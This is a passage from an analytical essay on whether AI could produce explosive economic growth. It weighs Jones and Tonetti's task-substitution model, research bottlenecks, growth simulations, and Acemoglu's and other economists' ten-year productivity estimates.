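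Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case of this effect, in which machines can never do 5% of tasks but become infinitely good at the other 95%. Their examples of work likely to stay with people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom. Output in this case stays finite, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the 5% they still do. In their simulations they set this rate at 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

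Output can rise enormously before growth slows. By the formula, perfecting 95% of tasks multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. If all displaced workers move to the remaining 5% of tasks, the multiple is about 72. The case for a compressed transition doesn't require growth to stay fast forever, so a permanent bottleneck of this size is a weaker objection than it looks. How long machines take to reach the 95% matters more.

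AI might also reduce the Baumol effect instead of adding to it. Benjamin Jones points out that services have become such a large part of the economy because nobody knew how to make them much more productive. Combine harvesters couldn't help with medical diagnosis or legal contracts, but AI could. If so, it would improve some of the tasks that have held growth back most, whereas computers mainly made calculation cheaper.

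### Clancy and Besiroglu on the last quarter of tasks

In the 2023 debate, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20%, with most of that probability on growth near the bottom of the explosive range. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and the research group Epoch AI, put it at 65%. Both assumed that AI could already perform most or all human tasks, so they disagreed much more about economics than about AI.

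Besiroglu accepted that tasks depend on one another but thought Clancy exaggerated how much. He thought that if AI did 75% of tasks, a tenfold increase in "digital workers" would, on a conservative estimate, raise output as much as doubling all human labour. That increase is easy to achieve because digital workers are only computations on chips. He also claimed that AI could raise output ten- to a hundredfold even if it could never do the remaining 25% of tasks.

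We can test this with Jones and Tonetti's formula if we treat the 25% of tasks as 25% of today's costs. We calculate the multiples below by assuming that AI is infinitely productive at the other 75%.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers idle | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4 | 25 | 64 |
| Displaced workers and equipment moved | 7.2 | 10 | 16 | 102 | 256 |

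If everyone moves, his range corresponds almost exactly to σ from 0.4 to 0.7, though at σ = 0.3 he is somewhat too optimistic. If displaced workers stay idle, even a tenfold gain requires σ above 0.6. If people stay where they are, his claim about ten times as many digital workers holds only if σ is at least about 0.34. At σ = 0.3, no number of digital workers could double output unless some people moved.

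A tenfold gain also has to come quickly to count as explosive growth. At 20% a year, output rises tenfold in about 13 years and a hundredfold in about 25. Besiroglu said explosive growth was likely if AI went from doing few tasks to doing many over a period "on the order of decades". That is fast enough if the eventual gain is a hundredfold, but for a tenfold gain the shift would have to take little more than one decade.

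Clancy replied that people have been automating work for a long time, yet growth has stayed steady. Machines took over the unloading of ships, much assembly-line work and nearly all calculation. As in Besiroglu's argument, owners could build as many of these machines as they liked, and displaced workers moved to other jobs. Besiroglu also expected investors to concentrate on automating whatever was holding production back, since that would be most profitable. Clancy agreed, but said this has always been true.

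Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production, and firms had to make many expensive changes at once to use them. An AI that can do anything a person can might take over many tasks in one go. Developers can also improve AI partly by buying more computing power, which investment can increase much faster than the number of engineers. Clancy pointed out that the enormous growth in computing for AI over the previous decade hadn't sped up the economy.

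In the model, both can be right about the past, because automation at a constant rate gives steady growth however impressive the machines are. Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires automation to accelerate or become complete. Clancy doubted it would do either, because he expected "a billion little bottlenecks", including physical work, missing training data, licences and customers who want to deal with a person. He thought no single bottleneck would be enough, but together they would keep slowing AI down. Besiroglu thought such obstacles would probably delay explosive growth but not prevent it, and ended by calling any probability from 25% to 75% reasonable.

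Clancy was also wary of using growth models so far outside the conditions they were built to explain. This is an equally good reason for caution about Besiroglu's hundredfold gain and about the claim that infinite productivity at all cognitive work would add only 19%.

### The evidence on substitution

Nobody has directly measured σ for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, drawing on studies of a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. They cite Gechert and colleagues' review of many studies, which argues for an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval.

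Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits on σ. When wages rise, firms can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, and σ measures how easily they can do that. But firms can also give machines some tasks that people used to do. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour include both responses, so they should be higher than σ.

If they are right, a σ of 0.75 and the top of Besiroglu's range are both hard to defend, and a tenfold gain at σ = 0.4 is more plausible. But the estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and equipment prices, and nobody has seen how firms respond when a third of their tasks become free. A firm that can't do without a task this year might redesign its product within ten years to eliminate the task.

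The falling income share of computers is evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't establish how far below. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better machines reduce capital's share of income, while using machines for new tasks increases it. The computer share may therefore have risen in the late 1990s because firms were quickly finding new uses for computers. If firms also find new uses for AI quickly, its share of the economy could rise for a long time even with σ well below 1.

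Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that beliefs about weak links account for much of the gap between economists' growth forecasts and those of AI researchers and chief executives. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) traces its disagreement with Charles Jones largely to the same question. Both are probably right, but σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is only one of the factors that matter. With σ at 0.3, automating cognitive work multiplies output by 1.19 if displaced workers and equipment stay idle. Moving them to other tasks raises that figure to 1.78, while leaving them idle and raising σ to 0.5 raises it to 1.50. In both cases, the share of tasks that AI can do matters more than σ or whether workers and equipment move.

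### Bottlenecks in research

The case for a compressed transition depends mostly on research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the task model to a laboratory or research institute with a fixed budget. AI's effect on its progress depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how productive AI is at them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another. He represents the last factor with a parameter θ, where θ = −1 is equivalent to σ = 0.5.

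Ahmadpoor and Jones provided some direct evidence for this value in 2019, when they estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The median estimate was about −1, and all were below zero, which means that σ was below 1 in every field. However, they measured how results varied with the people on a project, and AI might not combine with people in quite the same way.

Jones also argues from experience. His computer takes about a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand. Economists don't seem to have sped up their understanding of the economy by anything close to that factor, though he admits this is hard to measure. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein shapes, won its makers a Nobel Prize, but researchers still have to do many experiments to get from a protein's shape to a cancer drug. Mistakes can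 also be a bottleneck, since a 98% success rate is excellent on a test but too low for the parts of a rocket.

About two thirds of research spending goes to people and a third to equipment, buildings and materials. If machines became infinitely productive at everything that third pays for, Benjamin Jones's model implies that research would speed up by a factor of 2.25 at θ = −1. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 1.5 for the same share and the same σ. The first figure is higher because Benjamin Jones lets the laboratory move its budget to the remaining tasks, which is the same adjustment as moving the displaced workers in the table above. Some equipment, such as telescopes and centrifuges, isn't AI. If AI improves only half of what the third pays for, the factor is 1.44.

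Progress speeds up much more when AI also takes over researchers' own tasks. If AI is infinitely productive at the tasks it takes over and θ = −1, automating 25% of researchers' tasks makes research 4 times as fast, and automating 90% makes it 225 times as fast. Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse mean by a century in a decade. To reach that pace, infinitely productive AI would have to take over about half of researchers' tasks. If AI took over 80%, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now.

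So a compressed transition doesn't require full automation of research. Progress can't speed up without limit unless research is fully automated, but a tenfold speed-up requires automating only part of it, and how much depends on the strength of the bottlenecks. In Jones's formula, the share of researchers' tasks that AI must take over for a tenfold speed-up rises from about half to about 70% if σ is 0.3.

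Equipment could be a more serious obstacle. Suppose again that AI improves only half of what the non-labour third of the budget pays for. Combining two of Jones's formulas shows that AI would then need to take over about 78% of researchers' tasks at σ = 0.5, or about 95% at σ = 0.3, to make research ten times as fast. Karnofsky worried that AI might automate only 99% of research. Under the same assumptions, automating 99% of researchers' tasks would still speed research up 33-fold at σ = 0.5 and 12-fold at σ = 0.3. A 99% limit therefore looks less damaging to the compressed transition than he feared, provided the last 1% isn't an unusually slow or expensive part of the work.

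The requirement is likely to differ greatly from field to field. Jones expects AI to help most where researchers already do everything on a computer, as in pure mathematics and software, and least where experiments are a large part of the work. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, similarly contrasts software, which AI can write and test thousands of times without touching the physical world, with drugs and chips, which need physical testing. AI research could therefore progress very fast while medicine progresses much more slowly.

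Jones also calculates his numbers for a single laboratory that can hire people and buy equipment at today's prices. He considers this reasonable because research is only about 3% of the economy. But if AI sped up every field at once, demand for experimenters and laboratory space would rise, and both would become expensive. His multiples describe the first burst of progress, before ideas get harder to find. He cites evidence that this happens, both for economic growth as a whole and for computer chips, so he expects a surge in AI's abilities to speed up research more at first than in later years.

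## Simulations of when growth would accelerate

To estimate when AI would speed up the whole economy, and not just one laboratory, an economist has to follow the gains over time, as research improves machines, better machines raise output, and higher output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases of this in the second half of their paper. In one case, Americans in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at its old rate. In the other, income becomes infinite before 2060. Both cases use the same equations and the same σ of 0.3, and they differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

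### From output to ideas and back

Each year in the simulation, firms do every task with a machine or a person, whichever costs less. The economy invests a fifth of its output in equipment and buildings, spends a small fixed share on research, and consumes the rest. Research adds to the stock of ideas, which make machines better at every task and people slightly better too. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people for more tasks. Output rises, and the research budget rises with it, in a cycle that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

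The weak links described in the previous section slow the flywheel, and so does the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

growth rate of ideas = q × R ÷ Q³

Q is the stock of ideas, R is research spending and q is a constant. Because Q is cubed, research spending has to grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1%. Output in the simulated economy also starts out growing at about 3% a year, 2% from income per person and 1% from population. Growth speeds up only if new ideas raise output enough to make research spending grow faster than that.

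The timing of the acceleration depends on how much new ideas improve machines. When the stock of ideas grows by 1%, machines become about 4% better in the slower case and about 10% better in the faster one. People become 0.5% better in both. Jones and Tonetti take the two machine figures from historical US data, using the private business sector for the slower case and the computer industry for the faster one.

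### Estimating past automation with ChatGPT

No statistical agency measures how fast machines improve at individual tasks, so Jones and Tonetti infer this from productivity data and the rate at which firms have automated tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the automation rate from the literature on each industry, after considering hiring research assistants to do it.

ChatGPT first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector. Each task had to be something people could in principle do, and had to exist both in 1950 and today. ChatGPT then estimated, roughly decade by decade, how far firms had automated each task, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the answers. For private business, the automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

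They call this measurement "heroic", and it is rough. Their published instructions for the car industry tell ChatGPT to consider the fraction of farms that had automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture version. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

The next step uses these estimates to find out how much faster machines have improved than people. For private business since 1950, it goes roughly like this:

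- Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in workers' share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
- Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did, which left more workers for each remaining task. Dividing 1.7% by 1 − σ, or 0.7, gives the effect on labour productivity, about 2.4% a year.
- That leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and for every other source of growth.
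- TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so machines must have supplied all of it and slightly more. But machines account for only about 35% of costs. To have this effect, they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The 3.6-point figure is a minimum if firms tend to automate the tasks on which they spend the most labour, but the simulations use it as an exact value.

If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, halving it cuts the gap between machines and people in private business from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the computer industry, the gap falls from 9.5 points to 2.0, which is less than the original estimate for private business. Jones and Tonetti report this check for their historical results but not for the simulations. With a gap of 0.1, the private-business simulation would have almost no flywheel.

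### The two paths

In the private-business case, growth in income per person starts at 2% a year and rises very gradually, reaching only 2.5% by 2075 according to Jones and Tonetti. (Their income figures suggest that it gets there somewhat sooner, since income seems to gain about another 19% on the old trend between 2060 and 2080.) They run this case under three assumptions: machines can eventually do every task, 3% of tasks are always left to people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so on this calibration, whether AI can automate the last few per cent of work hardly matters over that period.

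Some of the acceleration may not come from AI. To match the historical data, Jones and Tonetti include a drag of 0.6% a year on productivity, which they let fade slowly to zero. Growth rises as the drag fades, even without the flywheel. They don't separate the two effects, but the drag is large compared with an increase in growth from 2% to 2.5%.

The computing case assumes that machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion "notably slow" because it takes about forty years from the start of the simulation.

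The start date was 2020, so we can already compare the first few years with reality. On the computing path, income per person would grow by a little over 5% a year in 2026. In slides from May 2026, Jones still gives America's long-run rate as 2% and treats a rise above it as something AI might bring. The computing case is therefore better read as describing what would happen if all machines began to improve like computers. If they began in 2027, the dates above would come roughly seven years later.

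The numbers have also changed from draft to draft. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides had only one case, with σ at 0.5. The March 2026 draft lowered σ to 0.3 and introduced the two cases, and another draft followed in May. The May figures below come from Jones's slides.

| | Slower case: income above trend in 2040 | Slower case: income above trend in 2060 | Computing case: growth in 2030 | Computing case: growth in 2040 | Computing case: income in 2050 as a multiple of trend |
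|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 19% | – | – | – |
| March | 3% | 13% | 6.1% | 9.6% | 7.4 |
| May | 4% | 15% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 23.5 |

Revisions over about a month tripled simulated income in 2050 in the computing case but barely changed the slower case. In the May version, income per person grows about ninefold during the 2040s (calculated from the trend multiples), compared with about sevenfold over a century of growth at 2% a year. In terms of income, the model therefore produces a compressed transition, roughly twenty years after machines start to improve at the faster rate.

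Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. That seems right for tractors, ovens and hospital beds, which have never improved as fast as computers. It is less clear for cognitive work, because the price of running an AI model of fixed ability has been falling about tenfold a year, far faster than anything in the computing case. The computing case therefore probably assumes too much progress for most machines and too little for AI.

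### Why the long-run outcome is so sensitive

In Jones and Tonetti's model, whether growth eventually explodes depends on a single number, Φ. In the long run, when total output grows by 1%, the research and automation this growth funds raise output per person by Φ%. This result applies to the version of the model in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

Suppose Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1% a year. The extra people raise total output by 1%, which leads to a gain of 0.95% in output per person. That gain also raises total output, which leads to a further gain of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90%, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives

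long-run growth per person = Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. At Φ = 0.95, the sum is 19% a year. At 0.90 it would be 9%, and at 0.80 only 4%. When Φ reaches 1, the rounds stop shrinking and their sum has no limit. Above 1, growth explodes even if the population is constant.

The private-business case has a Φ of 0.95 and the computing case has 2.06. Both come from the same formula:

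Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × θ)

The 1/3 reflects how hard ideas are to find, since research spending must grow three times as fast as ideas. The 0.5 is the improvement in people for each 1% of new ideas, and θ is the corresponding improvement in machines, which is 4.13 for private business and 9.96 for computing. The 0.57 combines machines' long-run share of income, about 36%, with the fact that higher output pays for more machines.

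The private-business case is so close to 1 that small changes can raise it above 1. The table changes one assumption at a time. Jones and Tonetti report only the unchanged case and the computing case; the other rows are calculated with their formulas.

| Change to the private-business case | Φ | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| Automation at half ChatGPT's rate | 0.57 | 1.3% a year |
| No change | 0.95 | 19% a year |
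| People improve by 1% for each 1% of new ideas | 1.12 | Explosive |
| Research must grow 2.5 times as fast as ideas, not 3 | 1.14 | Explosive |
| Machines improve as in computing | 2.06 | Explosive |

In Jones and Tonetti's approximate version of the formula, Φ reaches 1 if machines take over 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year. They estimate the actual rate at 1.7%, but that estimate relies on ChatGPT's reading of seventy years of industrial history, which is too imprecise for a difference of 0.05 percentage points to be meaningful.

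A misprint in the parameters can change whether simulated growth explodes. The March draft lists two parameters for how much worse machines are at the hardest tasks. With the values as printed, Φ would be about 1.13 in the private-business case, and growth would explode. Swapping the two values gives exactly the 0.95 and 2.06 that Jones and Tonetti report, so the table probably lists them in the wrong order.

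However, Φ is much less useful for predicting growth over the next few decades than in the distant future. In the January version, Φ was 1.40, well into the explosive range, yet income in 2060 was only 19% above trend. A rough formula in the slides put the explosion 178 years away. The March version isn't explosive in the private-business case, and income in 2060 is 13% above trend. Lowering σ helped to reverse the model's long-run prediction but changed the forecast for 2060 by only a few per cent. At Φ = 0.95, growth rises towards 19% so slowly that it is still around 3% in 2080.

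A modest adjustment to the private-business case therefore can't produce a forecast of rapid change. That would require machines to improve much faster, or research to grow much faster than the economy that pays for it.

### Research effort that outruns the economy

The research equation above is essentially the one MacAskill and Moorhouse use to argue for a century of technological progress in a decade. They set the exponents at 0.75 for research effort and 2.4 for the growing difficulty of ideas, while Jones and Tonetti use 1 and 3. If research effort grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows at almost the same rate under both choices, 0.31% a year with the first pair and 0.33% with the second.

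The two sides disagree about research effort, but hardly at all about how quickly ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow between 5-fold and 25-fold a year once it matches human effort. Jones and Tonetti fix research at a constant share of output, so in the private-business case research effort grows by about a third in ten years. In their model, a single process automates both goods and ideas, so research gets cheaper only as fast as everything else. Benjamin Jones's results for laboratories suggest that this assumption is too restrictive, at least in fields where researchers do everything on a computer.

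Coey makes a related criticism of the January draft. He points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it treats a better way to train AI the same as a better way to lay bricks and gives no special role to AI that improves AI. He would also add digital workers, a separate kind of labour that firms could increase by investing in AI. This could matter a great deal, because slow-growing human labour is the main drag on output in the model.

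Some of Coey's other suggestions would have less effect on the dates. AI might help scientists to find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. It might also make people more productive by working alongside them on the tasks that hold output back. The table above includes a modest version of each change. Either would eventually make growth explosive, but judging by the January version, a Φ of 1.1 or 1.2 would make little difference by 2060.

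He also expects firms to aim research at bottlenecks because doing so is profitable, whereas in the model each new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task. Clancy's reply to Besiroglu applies here too. Firms have always had this incentive, so the historical automation rate already includes its effects. The criticism is stronger if AI makes bottlenecks easier to solve, not just more profitable to work on.

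Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek examine self-improving AI in a 2025 manuscript, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* Jones and Tonetti list it among the works in which explosive growth becomes possible once AI automates both goods and ideas. The outcome depends heavily on how fast AI research runs into diminishing returns, as the equation from MacAskill and Moorhouse shows. If AI systems do all the research on AI software with a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S therefore rises in proportion to the level of software technology A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up by itself if λ, the exponent on research effort, is larger than β, the exponent for the difficulty of ideas.

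With the economy-wide values of 0.75 and 2.4, progress would slow down quickly. An explosion in software alone would therefore require ideas in AI research to get harder to find much more slowly than usual. That is possible, since β differs between fields, but economy-wide data can't show whether it is true. Even if software did improve explosively, it would raise GDP a lot only if it let machines take over many more tasks, as the static formula showed.

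Investment can also make growth accelerate early in a simulation. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI published GATE, an interactive model for exploring automation scenarios. In GATE, automation comes from spending on computing power, much as it does with Coey's digital workers. Investors can double their spending on chips in a year, while the human workforce takes decades to double, so a feedback loop that depends on chips can run much faster than one that depends on people. But a model like this can make it too easy to turn money into automated work. It leaves out waits for licences, staff retraining and customers who would rather deal with a person, unless someone adds them.

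### If robots arrive around 2030

The blogger Peter McCluskey, who heard Jones give a talk on the model, accepts much of it but thinks automation will happen far sooner than even in the computing case. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the May version, mainly because he thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical worker at physical tasks by around 2030. After that, σ would stop mattering for human labour because people would no longer be the weak links, though energy supply might be the next weak link.

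McCluskey is right that the historical data can't rule this out. Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023, before capable AI systems could have had much effect on them. But he seems wrong to attribute the slow growth in Jones's simulations almost entirely to the low σ. The private-business and computing cases use the same σ, and changing how fast machines improve is enough to move the economy from 2.5% growth to explosive growth. This supports his decision to focus on robots and the pace of automation.

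McCluskey needs automation to speed up a great deal, though. By ChatGPT's estimate, people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. To reduce that to 1% by 2040, firms would have to automate about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate and four times the rate in the computer industry. His main evidence is METR's finding that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, and he claims that the pattern will extend to physical work. This is a large extrapolation, because METR's tasks are mostly software. He argues that robots' software already learns well enough and mainly needs more data and computing power, so the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. If he is right, the date depends on how quickly companies can design, build and pay for the robots.

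In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch to a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper than a person, without having to get regulatory approval or rebuild factories. Past delays still affect the results indirectly, because they slowed the historical automation that ChatGPT estimated. The private-business case therefore assumes, in effect, that firms will adopt AI about as slowly as they adopted earlier machines.

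## Economists' estimates of productivity gains over ten years

Jones and Tonetti's simulations run to 2060 and beyond, but other economists have estimated how much AI will add to productivity in the next ten years. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) puts the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at no more than 0.66% over the whole decade. American TFP has recently grown by about 1% a year, so this gain would equal about eight months of ordinary growth.

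### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, TFP rises by that task's share of total costs multiplied by the percentage saved. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of all costs and new software makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same things with 0.2% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2%.

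Cheaper bookkeeping may also lead firms to order more of it and some bookkeepers to change jobs. The theorem lets economists ignore these effects as long as markets work well and the change is small, because a worker who moves was already worth about as much in the old job as in the new one. For the same reason, the elasticity of substitution σ, which mattered in the growth models, hardly matters here. With Acemoglu's numbers, the theorem gives a gain of 0.66%. The task model from the section on growth theory gives 0.68% if σ is 0.3 and workers and equipment can move (by arithmetic).

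So Acemoglu needs only two numbers, the share of tasks that AI will affect within ten years and the average saving on them. Each is itself a product of two others:

TFP gain = (19.9% × 23%) × (27% × 53.5%) = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks. He bases this on ratings from Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes.

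Even when AI can do a task, a firm may find it too expensive to set up. Svanberg and colleagues studied this problem for computer vision, or AI that interprets images. They found that, at the costs of the time, firms could profitably automate only 23% of vision work, measured by wages. Acemoglu applies this 23% to every kind of task exposed to AI over the next ten years.

Acemoglu's 27% is the average of two results. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on short writing tasks by 40%, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour. Newer trials give a wider spread of results. Because AI saves only labour costs, Acemoglu multiplies the 27% by labour's share of costs, 53.5%.

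An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in April 2024, gave 0.71%. A labour share of 57% instead of 53.5% would explain the difference.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends heavily on context, and there is no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. He assumes that AI will save about a quarter as much on these tasks as on easy ones, and that they make up roughly a quarter of the tasks AI affects. That lowers his estimate of the TFP gain to 0.53%. His distinction has held up fairly well in one respect, since AI has improved fastest in mathematics and software, where developers can check the answers.

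GDP should rise by more than total factor productivity (TFP), because firms buy more equipment when it becomes more productive. If the stock of equipment and buildings grows at the same rate as output, GDP rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income, or about 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade. Acemoglu estimates that a large investment boom would raise the GDP gain to between 1.4% and 1.56%. Even that would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

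The 23% is probably the weakest of the four inputs. A firm that wants a vision system to inspect its bread rolls may have to pay for cameras, pictures of faulty rolls and engineers to train the system. One language model can help with thousands of tasks for the price of a subscription, and models keep getting cheaper to run. But firms still have to connect AI to their records and check its work, and these costs fall more slowly. The true share over ten years could easily be much higher than 23% but still far from 100%.

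### Other inputs and other estimates

Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate changes to several of them make a big difference to the result. The figures below are an arithmetic example, not a forecast.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Share of tasks affected | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 0.66% |
| AI could affect 40% of tasks, not 19.9% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| Firms profit from using AI on 80% of those tasks, not 23% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
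| AI saves 50% of labour costs, not 27% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| All three changes | 32% | 8.6% |

No single change brings the gain above a quarter of a percentage point a year. All three changes together raise it 13-fold, to about 0.8 percentage points a year, which would nearly double recent growth in total factor productivity.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) keep Acemoglu's formula but choose the inputs from their own reading of the evidence, with higher values for the share of tasks that AI could affect and the share that firms would profit from automating. In a later article, *Ignore the doomsayers*, they give the resulting productivity gain as 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68.

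The bottom of Aghion and Bunel's range is about the same as Acemoglu's estimate, but their median is ten times as high. If AI saved only 14.4% on each task, as Acemoglu assumes, it would have to affect about 47% of the economy's tasks within ten years to match that median. That could happen if AI were able to affect 60% of tasks and firms found it worthwhile on nearly 80% of those. The formula therefore gives little support to either a low or a high forecast without good evidence for its inputs, and there is little such evidence.

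Aghion and Bunel also estimate the gain from historical precedents. It is 0.8 percentage points a year if AI adds as much to productivity growth as the information-technology boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s did, and 1.3 points if it adds as much as electrification did in the 1920s. But the 1920s boom came about forty years after Edison began selling power, so a gain of 1.3 points a year over the next decade would require AI to have already got through most of a similar delay or to have a much shorter one.

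The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a more detailed version of the task method. *Miracle or Myth*, a 2024 OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, combines productivity gains on individual tasks with each industry's exposure to AI and likely rate of adoption, then adds up the effects using a model of how industries buy from one another. It estimates a gain over ten years of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in TFP, or 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity (output per hour worked). Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended this work to the G7 countries, with an upper estimate of 1.3 points of labour productivity a year for the most exposed countries.

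The lowest of the recent institutional estimates comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. In September 2025 its economist Alexander Arnon projected that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and by 3.7% by 2075 (reported in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The 2035 figure is more than twice Acemoglu's TFP estimate for the first decade, but most of the growth effect fades after that. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a list of published forecasts, notes that Arnon takes 40% of labour income to be exposed to automation. This is twice the exposure Acemoglu assumes, though both project small gains.

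| Estimate | Method | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Share of tasks × cost saving | Ten years | TFP: about 0.07 points a year |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Exposure of labour income to automation | To 2035 | Productivity: about 0.15 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's formula with other inputs | Ten years | TFP: 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, median 0.68 |
| OECD, 2025 | Task gains, exposure and adoption by industry | Ten years | Labour productivity: 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in highly exposed countries |
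| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Exposure of occupations to automation | Ten years after widespread adoption | Labour productivity: just under 1.5 points a year |

The rows are not directly comparable. Labour productivity usually rises by more than TFP because it also includes the effect of extra equipment. In the OECD's 2024 results, it rises by about one and a half times as much. At that ratio, the Goldman Sachs figure would be equivalent to about 1 point of TFP. The Goldman Sachs estimate also covers only the period after most businesses have adopted AI, so it is compatible with almost no gains before 2035.

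Even the highest estimate in the table would raise American growth from about 2.5% a year to about 4%. That would be a very large change for a finance ministry, though far from explosive growth. However, the methods behind these estimates could hardly produce a much larger number.

### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu's formula multiplies a share of costs by the share of those costs that AI saves. Neither can be more than 100%, so the result can't be either. If AI did all of the economy's work at no cost, output would double under the formula, whereas ten years of growth at 20% a year would multiply it by about six. The formula therefore can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs.

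Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. It is accurate when AI saves 14% on 5% of tasks. But suppose all cognitive work, about a third of costs, became free. The theorem's formula gives a gain of 33%, while the task model gives 78% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3 and displaced workers and equipment can move to other tasks. More than half of that larger gain comes from reallocation, which the theorem leaves out.

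The formula also leaves out some ways AI could raise productivity. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the four that Acemoglu distinguishes. AI can take over tasks from people, make people better at the tasks they keep, improve machines at work they already do, and lead to new tasks and products. The 0.66% estimate covers only the first two. The third could be large, given that Jones and Tonetti attribute essentially all American TFP growth since 1950 to better machines.

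New products are harder to judge. Acemoglu points out that some of them, such as algorithms for manipulating people online, may add to GDP while making people worse off. This is a good reason not to treat GDP as a measure of welfare, but a weaker reason to leave new products out of a forecast of how much the economy will change, since harmful products change it too.

Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out later models, since the exposure ratings and the two trials of cost savings date from the time of GPT-4 and earlier systems. Better models would probably increase both the number of tasks AI can affect and the saving on each one, and the table of changed inputs shows how quickly such increases multiply. Acemoglu could reply that businesses will spend much of the decade adopting existing tools, which seems right for 2027 but less so for 2034.

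AI's largest effect on productivity may come from faster research. American TFP now grows by about 1% a year, largely because people find better ways of doing things. If AI raised that to 1.5% for ten years, TFP would end the decade about 5% higher than otherwise, more than seven times Acemoglu's total. A sum of cost savings on today's tasks would not include any of this gain. According to Karger and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel think AI's productivity gains will probably be temporary unless it also automates idea production.

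A discovery made in 2030 may not affect productivity until after 2035, so Acemoglu's omission of research matters less over ten years than it would over thirty. His estimate is a reasonable answer to a narrow question about how much businesses will save by using roughly the AI of 2023 for their existing work. It is at most weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument for a century of progress in a decade, because that argument depends on AI doing most research, which Acemoglu's method excludes.

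### Growth forecasts that assume rapid progress

Acemoglu's figure is low because of what he assumes about AI. Other economists might instead give low forecasts because they expect bottlenecks to slow the economy even if AI becomes extremely capable. One can tell these reasons apart by asking people how fast the economy would grow if AI advanced rapidly.

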